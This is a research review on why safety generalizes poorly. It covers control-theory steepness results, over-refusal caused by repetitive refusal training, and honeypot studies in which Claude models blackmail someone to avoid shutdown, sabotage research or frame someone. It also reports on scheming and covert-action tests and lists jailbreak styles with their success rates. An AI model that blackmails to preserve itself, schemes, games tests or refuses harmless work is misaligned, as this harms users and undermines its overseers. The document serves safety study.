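- In at least one direction that determines α, deviations persist to some extent and outside pushes have an effect.

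The proof shows that the steepness of the ordinary controller is at most 2‖A‖‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖(1 + 2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖), and that the steepness of the safe controller is at least α³‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖ / (1 − ‖A‖). The theorem follows from dividing the second bound by the first and dropping the factor 1/(1 − ‖A‖), because it is always above 1.

The bracketed factor can be arbitrarily large if ‖A‖ is small enough. It can also be below 1, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that the safe mapping is steeper.

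### One dimension worked through

In the corridor example with B = R = 1, whether the safe mapping is guaranteed to be steeper than the ordinary one depends on A. Here α = 1, the first assumption requires A to be below about 0.26, and the guaranteed factor is 1/(6A). At A = 0.05 the factor is 3.3, so the safe mapping must be at least 3.3 times as steep as the ordinary one. At A = 0.2 the factor is only 0.83, so the safe mapping is not guaranteed to be steeper.

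The exact controllers are also easy to calculate in one dimension. Both steering rules have the form u = −k·x, where a larger k means a stronger correction. For the safe rule, k = Q/(1 − A) until k reaches A at Q = A(1 − A). For larger Q, k stays at A, which removes the whole remaining deviation in one step. For the ordinary rule, k = A·P/(1 + P), where P solves P = Q + A²P/(1 + P). The table shows the two rules at A = 0.2.

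| Task's penalty for being off-centre (Q) | Ordinary correction (k) | Safe correction (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.100 |
| 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.068 | 0.200 |
| 1.00 | 0.101 | 0.200 |

The ordinary correction grows gradually over the whole range of tasks. The safe correction changes only over the first 16% of the range and is constant after that. Both are steepest near Q = 0, where the slope is A/(1 − A²) for the ordinary controller and 1/(1 − A) for the safe one.

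| A | Steepest slope, ordinary | Steepest slope, safe | True ratio | Ratio the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 1.05 | 21 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.208 | 1.25 | 6 | 0.83 |

The safe mapping is much steeper in both cases. The theorem is inconclusive at A = 0.2 because its bound is loose, with an upper limit for the ordinary controller that is nearly six times the true value.

The ratio reaches 21 at A = 0.05 only because the ordinary controller has so little to do when deviations nearly vanish by themselves. The safe mapping is slightly less steep there than at A = 0.2. An arbitrarily large ratio therefore does not mean that safety becomes arbitrarily hard to learn.

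In this setting, "safety" means keeping the cost of the same task low under the worst pushes, which many engineers would call robust performance. The theorem does not cover a separate limit, such as a ban on touching people, and only the penalty Q varies between tasks.

### What the experiments found

Slutzky and colleagues first checked the steepness numerically. They generated 90 random systems without enforcing the theorem's assumptions and estimated each mapping's Lipschitz constant from thousands of tasks. The safe mapping was consistently steeper, even in systems the theorem did not cover.

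In three settings, they then trained student agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and tested the students on new tasks.

- **Linear control.** The students learned a ten-dimensional version of the problem above from 800 training tasks.
- **A simulated quadcopter.** Each task was a target position, with 30 for training and 10 for testing. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes. Another learned to fly against an adversary that pushed the quadcopter with up to 20% of its weight.
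- **A language-model agent.** A model with one billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B, learned to create and update customer records in a web browser, with 24 kinds of task for training and 6 for testing. The teacher was GPT-5.2. The safe version had instructions to warn the user before saving personal data, for example, or before entering a phone number without ten digits.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
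|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, resists pushes | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.33 | 25 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Language-model agent | Ordinary | 15.8% | 16.9% |

For the first two settings, the error is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, relative to the size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 145 corresponds to a typical difference of about 12%, 194 to about 14% and 25 to about 5%. For the language-model agent, the error is the percentage of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

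All the students imitated their teachers well on familiar tasks, or about equally well in the case of the language model. On new tasks, the students with safe teachers did clearly worse than the others. Because the training errors were similar, more training on the same tasks would probably not have removed the difference.

In a further experiment, the students learned the best controllers directly from 64,000 tasks, so they did not have to infer them from sample actions. The ordinary student's error rose only from 13 on training tasks to 14 on new ones, while the safe student's rose from 1.2 to 1,266. However, Slutzky and colleagues computed the safe controllers with an approximate numerical search, so part of this error may reflect irregularities in the teacher that no student could predict. In a 20-dimensional version, the safe student also had a higher error on its training tasks than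 the ordinary one, at 188 compared with 46.

### What the imitation errors leave out

None of these experiments varied only the number of training tasks. The quadcopter always had 30 tasks and the language-model agent always had 24. In linear control, the safe student's error was about a third as large with 64,000 tasks as with 800, and the ordinary student's error fell by a slightly smaller proportion. More tasks may help both students, but the two linear-control experiments also differed in what the students learned from, so the lower error can't be attributed to breadth alone.

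The errors also measure how far each student deviates from its teacher, rather than how often it enters a forbidden cube. A quadcopter that differs from its safe teacher by 12% may still avoid every cube, while one that differs by 2% could enter a cube if the difference comes at the wrong moment. The student of the ordinary teacher had the smallest error, but its teacher ignored the cubes, so it could easily have flown into more of them than the student with the larger error. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable, which makes rewards hard to compare. Counting the steps each student spent inside a cube would have measured safety directly.

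Exact matching is a particular problem for the language-model agent. The safe teacher often wrote warnings to the user, and a student that gave the same warning in different words would be marked wrong. The safe demonstrations contained 2,673 actions and the ordinary ones 2,349, so following the safety rules added 324 actions, about 12% of the safe total. The gap between the two students on new tasks was 9 percentage points. Differently worded warnings, which would be harmless, could in principle account for the whole gap, but so could missing warnings, which would be a real failure of safety.

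This student also had to work out the safety rules from examples, because its own instructions did not include them. Developers can put such rules in an agent's instructions, as the researchers did for GPT-5.2. A one-billion-parameter model may also be worse than a larger one at inferring a general rule. The result is therefore weak evidence about large agents that receive explicit rules.

Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation. An agent that learns by trial and error experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, including dangerous situations that a careful teacher never enters. That could make safety easier or harder to generalize, and their experiments do not show which.

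They also cite earlier work as evidence that safety often fails to generalize where ability succeeds. One example is Kenton and colleagues' lava grid study, whose published results do not establish that safety lagged behind ability. The new experiments are better controlled because they compare the two kinds of teacher on the same tasks. But each safe student had to learn both to do the task and to do it safely, so a larger error could come from a failure in either part.

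### More tasks, or better-placed ones

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks is probably not enough and that safety needs fundamentally different methods. Their results support this most clearly for extra data on the same tasks, but do not show that adding new tasks would fail. A steeper mapping raises the number of tasks needed, and the corridor example shows by how much.

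Suppose engineers spread n training tasks evenly over the range of Q from 0 to 1, and on a new task the robot uses the controller for the most similar training task. No new task is further than 1/(2n) from a training task, so the error in k is at most Lip(K)/(2n). Adding tasks lowers this bound for both controllers, but to guarantee an error of no more than 0.01 at A = 0.2, the engineers need 11 tasks for the ordinary controller and 63, about six times as many, for the safe one.

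The number of training tasks needed grows quickly when tasks differ in several ways. If three independent settings mattered equally, an evenly spaced grid would need roughly 6³ = 216 times as many tasks for the safe controller. A developer limited to a fixed number of tasks could then see skill generalize well and safety generalize badly, even though both would improve with more variety.

Placing the tasks well reduces the number needed. The safe correction changes only while Q is below 0.16, so ten tasks there are enough for the same accuracy. The ordinary controller needs about six well-placed tasks. Good placement removes most of the safe controller's disadvantage because the safe mapping is steep in one small region and flat elsewhere. Adding tasks with Q above 0.16 would make the training set look broader without improving the safe controller.

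Engineers rarely know in advance where the right behaviour changes sharply. For the delivery robot, small differences in how crowded a corridor is might matter far more than large differences in its length. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that calling a new situation out-of-distribution is too crude, because it matters how far the situation is from training and in what ways. It recommends a broader training set as an obvious step that will help more if theory and experiments guide the choice of what to include.

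Sometimes the safe action changes discontinuously, as at the edge of a stairwell. The Lipschitz constant is then infinite, so no number of training tasks can guarantee a small error everywhere. More tasks near the edge still narrow the zone where the robot may choose wrongly, and a safety margin can cover what remains of that zone.

Slutzky and colleagues also suggest describing tasks in a way that simplifies their link to safe behaviour. In the customer-records experiment, the safe sequence of actions differs between creating an account and updating a contact, but the rule about ten-digit phone numbers is the same for both. A student that learned the rule would not need a separate demonstration for every kind of record. Some developers pursue a similar aim by teaching models the reasons for safe behaviour as well as the actions.

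## What refusal training teaches and why it causes over-refusal

Ordinary refusal training pairs harmful requests with short refusals. Developers can vary the requests as much as they like, but the refusals are nearly all alike, so the data show a model when to refuse but give little indication of why. This weakness is partly why some developers teach models the reasons for safe behaviour.

### Many requests, one answer

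In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this repetition in three public safety datasets. They calculated the share of neighbouring token pairs that were distinct in about 100,000 answers from each dataset. A low share means that the same phrases recur often.

| Source of the answers | Distinct token pairs |
|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 4.8% |
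| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.3% |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 15.2% |
| Tülu 3, general part | 20.5% |

Counting the prompts as well raised the figure for the Tülu 3 safety data to 21.8%, which means that much of the variety in that collection is in the prompts.

Repetitive answers matter because this kind of training only rewards a model for predicting the answer. If a question about poison and a question about forged invoices have the same answer, telling them apart doesn't improve the model's predictions. The model only has to learn when to begin the refusal, and it can use any feature of the request that predicts this correctly in training.

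Finished models show the same uniformity. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five words of two models' answers to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless requests and more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

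Researchers also tested whether learning to refuse differs from learning any other stock phrase. They trained one copy of a model to answer every harmful request with a fixed refusal, and another to answer with a fixed, fluent but unrelated sentence. Within about 100 training steps, both copies reproduced their sentence almost perfectly, even on harmful requests they had not seen. A third copy, trained on safe answers written for each request, did not settle into a fixed output. Learning the refusal therefore looked much like learning an arbitrary string. Both fixed-answer copies had still learned to recognize the harmful requests in this data set, but the experiment does not show which features of the requests they relied on.

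### A cue in place of a judgment

One possibility is that they recognized wording. Most harmful requests in training sound harmful, and most harmless ones do not.

| | Harmful purpose | Harmless purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | Common in training, with a refusal | Rare in training |
| Ordinary wording | Rare in training | Common in training, with a helpful answer |

A model that refuses whenever the wording is alarming will correctly handle the common cases, which are harmful requests that sound alarming and harmless requests that don't. It fails in the rare distinguishing situations, where it helps with harmful requests phrased in ordinary words and refuses harmless requests that contain an alarming word.

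Such refusals are easy to find. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 1B one of the harmless requests, "How can I smash my exam next week?", and it declined to help. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process, meaning a running computer program, on the grounds that it would not help harm any living being. Llama 3 8B also refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

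Harmless words can also become cues for refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the refusal applies to the whole request, so a model may also come to associate refusing with harmless parts such as "Can you help me" and the creation of a video. Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers.

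To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help getting documents out of one legally. They then rewrote the harmless versions at three further levels, each less like the original than the last. At the third level, the filing cabinet was gone and the request was about obtaining documents from an office.

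Before refusal training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training in which refusals had a weight of 0.2 and helpful answers 0.8, it refused 71.4% of them. It refused 70.6% at the first level of rewriting, 64.3% at the second and 45.4% at the third. The more a harmless request resembled a harmful one from training, the more likely the model was to refuse it. (Without any helpful answers in training, it refused every harmless version and 96.4% of even the most distant rewrites, which amounts to refusing nearly everything.)

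The gradient fits a learned cue, but the model refused even the distant rewrites far more often than it had before training. Resemblance to particular training requests therefore explains only part of the over-refusal. The model had also become much more likely to refuse in general.

### Safety knowledge that direct refusals leave unused

A model that relies on wording to decide what to refuse should also miss disguised harmful requests. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether refusal-trained models miss these requests because they lack the knowledge to recognize them or because they fail to use it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmful requests with direct refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They tested it on plain harmful requests and on four kinds of disguise, such as putting the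 request in the past tense or setting up a role-play in which the model speaks in code.

In the ordinary test, the model gave its single most likely answer. In a more lenient test, it produced up to 128 answers with some randomness, and an attack failed if at least one was safe. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Request | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
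| Popular jailbreak prompts | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Role-play in code | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge but that direct refusal training does not reliably bring it out. The table shows only that the model usually gave at least one safe answer in 64 attempts, and for 16 of the 50 persuasion attacks it gave none. Even a model that refused at random 5% of the time, without understanding the request, would refuse at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time. To rule this out, the researchers would need to sample answers to harmless requests in the same way and show that refusals are much rarer.

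A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They trained another copy on the same requests, but with answers in which GPT-4o first reasoned step by step about the request and how safe it was to answer. With one training answer per request, the success rate of attacks using popular jailbreak prompts fell from 45.5% to 4%, and attacks using code never succeeded. Past-tense attacks fell from 50% to 17% and persuasion from 92% to 44%. The requests were no more varied, so the improvement must have come from the answers. Some of it may reflect what the model learned from GPT-4o's reasoning rather than what it already knew.

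The study did not measure over-refusal. The average score on its tests of mathematics, programming and tool use rose slightly, but such tasks rarely sound dangerous. A model that had started refusing harmless requests on every sensitive topic could have achieved the same results.

Adding more data of the same kind helped less than improving the answers. Wang and colleagues increased the harmful requests from 800 to 5,000 and the ordinary ones from 2,500 to 30,000. The success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 7.5% to 3.5%, and that of past-tense attacks fell from 66% to 50%. But the success rate rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for popular jailbreak prompts and from 50% to 58% for attacks using code. The larger set also had a smaller share of refusals, 14% compared with 24%, which may explain some of the increase.

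### Refusals that later training erases

Companies often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues suspected that stock refusals are especially easy to lose because they are unlike anything else the model would write.

They trained three models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, using a different set of harmful requests for each model. Some copies learned fixed refusals, while others learned answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request and suggested something better. They tested every copy on 520 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows how often the answers were harmful.

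| Model | Safe answers in training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Written for the request | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Written for the request | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Written for the request | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The copies with answers written for each request were safer both before and after. In Llama 3, they also kept more of what they had learned, as their harmful answers rose by 26 percentage points, compared with 38 for the copies with fixed refusals. In Qwen2.5, harmful answers rose slightly more in the copies with request-specific answers, so those copies were safer afterward only because they started out safer.

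Fine-tuning Llama 3 on a few thousand school mathematics problems had a similar effect. The copy with fixed refusals went from refusing 60.6% of harmful requests to refusing 16.2%. The other copy did better, but its refusal rate still fell by about half, from 67.7% to 34.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much training has to change the model. Before safety training, the model is very unlikely to write a fixed refusal, so each example causes a large correction. In one measurement, the correction for a fixed refusal was eight times as large as for an answer tailored to the request. On this account, later training on ordinary text moves the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The tailored answers were also longer and more varied, so the measurement cannot separate these influences.

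For each harmful request, the researchers sampled 50 answers from a model. They trained one copy of the model to prefer the safe answer that was most natural for that model, and another to prefer the least natural safe answer. The copy trained on natural answers gave harmful answers 14.8% of the time right after training and 58.6% after harmless fine-tuning. For the copy trained on unnatural answers, the rates were 12.9% and 65.8%. Natural wording therefore modestly helped refusals survive fine-tuning.

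The study measured skill only on the kind of data the model had just been fine-tuned on, so it does not show that safety fades while skill in general survives. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of following ordinary instructions should be good at following them, but those examples gave it no practice at refusing. A fair comparison would test an older skill that the fine-tuning also left out, such as translation, and see whether it faded as much as refusal did.

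Training on specific answers instead of fixed refusals did not reduce over-refusal. On XSTest, the copy of Llama 3 trained on fixed refusals refused 9.2% of the harmless requests, and the copy trained on specific answers refused 9.6%. If repetitive answers were the main cause of over-refusal, varying them should have reduced it, so this result is evidence against that view.

### The price of refusing more widely

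Liu and colleagues blame over-refusal on repetitive answers, but their experiment changed the amount of safety data without varying its repetitiveness. They trained a small model on 100,000 examples and raised the share of safety data from none to all. Their false-refusal figure on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% at a share of 40% and 97% at 100%. The starting value is a problem, because a model with no refusal training should not refuse most harmless requests, and the study defines its measure only loosely. The result shows only that more refusals in the data went with more refusals of harmless requests.

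*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative experiment, in which the researchers wanted a model to refuse only part of a topic. It had to decline requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda aimed at a particular group, but still answer factual questions about the same election. They trained Qwen3 8B on about 40,000 manipulative requests, paired with refusals that the model itself had written when instructed to. On the first attempt, the model failed to write a usable refusal for 20% of the requests. These may have been the hardest cases, so instead of dropping them, the researchers retried with stronger instructions until only 0.2% of the requests lacked one.

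| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

In the first two rows, training on one topic seems to have made the model safe on every other, from weapons to fraud. Much of this apparent safety comes from refusing requests whether or not they are harmful. The same model refused 185 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, up from five. López-Ávila and colleagues say they cannot separate the gain in safety from the rise in over-refusal.

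The training data in this run contained only requests that the model should refuse, with no examples to show where refusing should stop. A model that refused nearly everything would have fit this data perfectly.

However, Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 finished open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. The table shows results for five of these models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline requests.

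| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen2.5 does well on both counts, and Airavata does badly on both. The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, which is far from the other models. Recalculating it from the audit's figures without Airavata gives about −0.38, which suggests a trade-off, though with so few models it could still be chance. The figures for harmful compliance are also uncertain, because the scores from the two language models used as judges had a correlation of only 0.36, compared with 0.99 for over-refusal.

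The findings of the audit and the political experiment are compatible. Developers who add refusals to a given model's training data and change nothing else can expect more over-refusal. But different developers start from different models and data, so some end up with fewer errors of both kinds. The audit covers only models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

### Showing the model where to stop

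If models over-refuse because nothing in training shows them where to stop refusing, developers can add harmless requests that closely resemble the ones to refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues used a generator to write harmless counterparts to manipulative requests in the training data. The two requests in each pair shared a subject and differed mainly in what the user wanted. They added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to a training set of refusals, and trained the model to keep answering them much as it had before.

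The test used 1,539 new pairs. Without the harmless counterparts in training, the model refused 91.9% of the harmful requests and 32.9% of the harmless ones. With them, it refused 87.7% and 4.2%, which means it answered about 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how harmful those 64 are. Many developers would accept it if the requests were for political persuasion, but not if they were for instructions on making a nerve agent.

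This was a separate training run from the one that reached 74% on XSTest, so it does not show that pairs would have fixed that model. The pairs may have taught this model to recognize a better sign of manipulation, or only to require more of the same sign before refusing, and either would produce these figures.

Xue and colleagues tried the same remedy with their rewritten requests. They trained two models to refuse harmful requests. One was also trained on about 22,000 general instructions with helpful answers, and the other on only 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. The model trained on general instructions refused 57.2% of ordinary user questions in one benchmark and 95.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 21.1% and 1.0% for the model trained on rewrites. The model trained on rewrites gave unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests somewhat more often, at 8.0%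 compared with 1.4%, but this was far below the 85.7% before any refusal training.

So 248 well-placed examples reduced over-refusal more than 22,000 general ones did. The size of the effect is doubtful, since a model that refuses nearly every arithmetic problem after seeing 22,000 helpful answers was probably trained badly in some other way. Contrary to the paper's text, refusals did not fall below their level before safety training on any benchmark.

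In a further comparison that did not rely on the weak baseline, replacing the close rewrites with more distant ones raised refusals of ordinary questions from 21.1% to 54.6% at the second level and 60.3% at the third. Unsafe answers fell from 8.0% to about 4%. The similarity between the harmless and harmful examples therefore made a large difference, as separating the cheese from the dish did in the maze experiments. A wide assortment of harmless requests does not by itself show a model where harm begins.

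The source of the helpful answers also affects over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues added 5,000 general harmless requests to their refusal data, with answers from an outside collection, and the model refused 15.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest. When they replaced those answers with the model's own, the refusal rate fell to 5.2%, though unsafe answers rose slightly elsewhere.

### Whether an over-refusing model is hedging

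An over-refusing model resembles a robot that was trained on too wide a range of motors and pushes every tray too gently. Both lose performance by being too cautious, but usually for different reasons. The robot is cautious because it cannot tell which motor it has. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process has all the information it needs but misclassifies the request as harmful.

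If a robot's caution goes away when it gets the missing information, the fault was hedging rather than something else. With the matched pairs, the model received no more information about each request than before, yet over-refusal fell by almost 29 percentage points. Most of those refusals therefore cannot have come from missing information.

Some refusals really are hedges. Suppose someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A worried parent and a poisoner could type the same words, so no boundary between requests will separate them. Let p be the share of people asking who mean harm, H the cost of helping one of them, and B the cost of turning away someone honest. Refusing is the better policy when

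p·H > (1 − p)·B.

If one person in 1,000 means harm and H is 500 times B, the left side is 0.5B and the right side is 0.999B, so the model should answer. If H is 5,000 times B, the left side is 5B and the model should refuse, even though it will turn away 999 honest people for every poisoner. That refusal is over-cautious towards nearly everyone who receives it but correct on average. More matched examples would not help, because the honest and harmful requests in each pair would be identical.

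This difference determines which of the robot engineers' remedies are useful. A hedging robot with memory can test its brakes. A model can similarly ask the user what the information is for, or rely on what the developer has established about the users, as in a service open only to pharmacists. This can help with the question about cleaners but is pointless for the one about the Python process. It is also less dependable than testing brakes, because a user who wants to poison someone can claim to be a parent.

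Training more on cases where the policy struggles also works well for refusals. Matched pairs do roughly what Mehta and colleagues' adaptive sampling did for the spacecraft with weak engines. Both approaches risk including cases that can't be solved. Their method used training time on landings that no policy could have managed, and a developer who collects every request that models get wrong will gather many that nobody could judge from the text alone.

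A language model can also limit its pessimism to the harm itself, just as the robot with the tray needs to slow down only near the wall. For example, it can often explain which cleaners to keep apart without describing how to produce a poisonous gas. But partial answers carry a risk. Using a strict standard for detailed, usable harmful content, Zhang and colleagues found it in 5.2% of answers from the model trained to explain itself and 4.0% of answers from the model with fixed refusals. Under a looser standard, the model with fixed refusals had the higher rate.

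Narrowing the training range, the simplest fix for an overly cautious robot, does not carry over to refusal training. The political training set covered a single topic, but training on it caused refusals far beyond that topic.

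## Whether broader safety training makes language models safer in new situations

Safety training can teach models to refuse more requests than developers intend, but developers do want models to behave well in new situations, including those that involve no harmful request. For example, an agent reading a company's email may find an opportunity to do harm that nobody suggested, and training it to decline harmful requests may not stop it from taking that opportunity.

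Anthropic found this weakness in its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct it and which kinds of training carried over to new situations.

### Three tempting situations

Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct with honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the three main ones, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the model handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man who is having an affair is about to wipe it. The model can threaten to expose the affair, or it can let the company wipe it.

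Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools. The honeypots were therefore out of distribution in both format and content, much like the browser tasks in which chat models attempted requests they would otherwise refuse. Most of the experiments involved further training of Claude Sonnet 4, which could not have read about the blackmail scenario because its pretraining ended before Anthropic published it.

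### Copying the test

The researchers first trained the model on scenarios that closely resembled the honeypots. They generated tens of thousands of these and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model behaved well. This training reduced average misconduct on the three honeypots only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then had the model write new answers with extra instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work within established rules. They deleted these instructions before training on the answers. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often than the old ones, which tended to ignore the chance to misbehave. Training on the new answers cut misconduct to about 3%. A partial rerun with 8,000 transcripts in every set gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

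A third data set was very different from the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act on more of the network without human approval, because recent attacks have moved faster than staff can respond. The model declines to name a threshold, suggests automatic action only for small and reversible measures, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

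| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Imitations of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitations, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Imitations, with ethical reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the larger set of imitations, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated assessment covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ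 in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

Near-perfect scores on a test can be misleading if the model was trained on close imitations of it. The model has learned what to do in that kind of scenario, so the test becomes less useful for detecting wider problems.

### Variety or better answers

Breadth may not explain the advice data's success, because those data also differed from the imitations in subject, format and how carefully the model had written the answers. Kutasov and colleagues separated some of these influences by removing steps from the process that produced the data.

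The process started from sections of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. A model drafted a user request based on one section and then revised it. It answered the request under instructions to follow the constitution, then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in its context. Skipping the final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, while skipping the revision of the requests raised it to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

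That is only three points below the rate with no extra training, although the requests were just as varied as before, so most of the benefit came from the answers. The imitations had reached 3% without any rewriting. One possible reason is that an imitation shows the model almost exactly what to do in the test, so even a mediocre explanation is enough, while advice to a user helps only if the model learns the reasons behind it and applies them to its own conduct. The imitation set was also about ten times as large, which may account for some of the difference.

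Researchers at OpenAI found something similar with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered fifteen traits and twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering. A comparison model received the same amount of training, all of the usual kind.

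The new model scored higon 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built separately. Its scores rose by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and fell significantly on three. To find out whether the conversations alone caused the improvement, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The varied situations therefore helped little when the reward did not favour the right behaviour in them.

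Training on a single field also improved behavior outside that field. When the 5% contained only conversations about health, the model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. These 19 tests are a different set from the 53, so we cannot compare the two counts to learn whether twelve fields work better than one. But the health results do show that training on a narrow range of subjects can produce a broad improvement if the reward is for something more general than the subject.

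Some of the tests came from work that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published in 2025 on training models not to scheme. These tests measure covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found improvements on these tests, including one for deceptive tool use, although their extra conversations did not specifically train good behaviour with tools.

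### Adding tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also tested breadth more directly. They started with reinforcement-learning exercises that varied in topic but mostly had the same form, a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak with little or no background. They kept the user's words fixed, added tool definitions to some exercises, and made the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) longer and more varied. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the exercises still did not resemble the honeypots.

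Mixing in these altered exercises made misconduct on the honeypots fall faster during training. The results section describes the improvement as small but significant, while the introduction says the training "substantially reduced" misconduct. The results section's description is safer to rely on because it accompanies the comparison itself.

Extra topics cannot explain the gain, because the user's requests were the same. But the experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it does not show which of them mattered. Some of the new system prompts were also written to make helping with the harmful request seem acceptable, so some of the training cases were harder as well as more varied. These cases may have been distinguishing situations, in the terms used for the maze experiments, because a model that simply obeys its instructions would behave differently in them from one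 that recognizes the harm.

The study did not score capability under the same shift. If the extra variety had also made the model much better at unfamiliar agent tasks, safety might still have lagged behind capability. If it had made the model worse at them, some of the apparent gain in safety could have come from the model failing to notice or carry out the blackmail. In one published answer, a model trained on the advice data identified the chance to blackmail Kyle, compared it with four other options and decided to comply with the shutdown, which is evidence against the second possibility in that case. But this is a single answer from a different training run, so it cannot settle the question for the averages.

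### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training for other skills might have generalized badly, or safety training might have left gaps in which the model reverts to behaviour learned in pretraining. They now favour the third explanation. On this account, a model that reads about an AI facing shutdown treats the text as the opening of a dramatic story and continues as an AI in such a story would. Pretraining data contain plenty of science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

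Researchers changed the AI's name in a version of the research-sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as Claude, though the rate was still high as Claude. This supports the idea because the name should not affect the ethics of sabotage, but it may affect whether the model draws on the character it learned in safety training.

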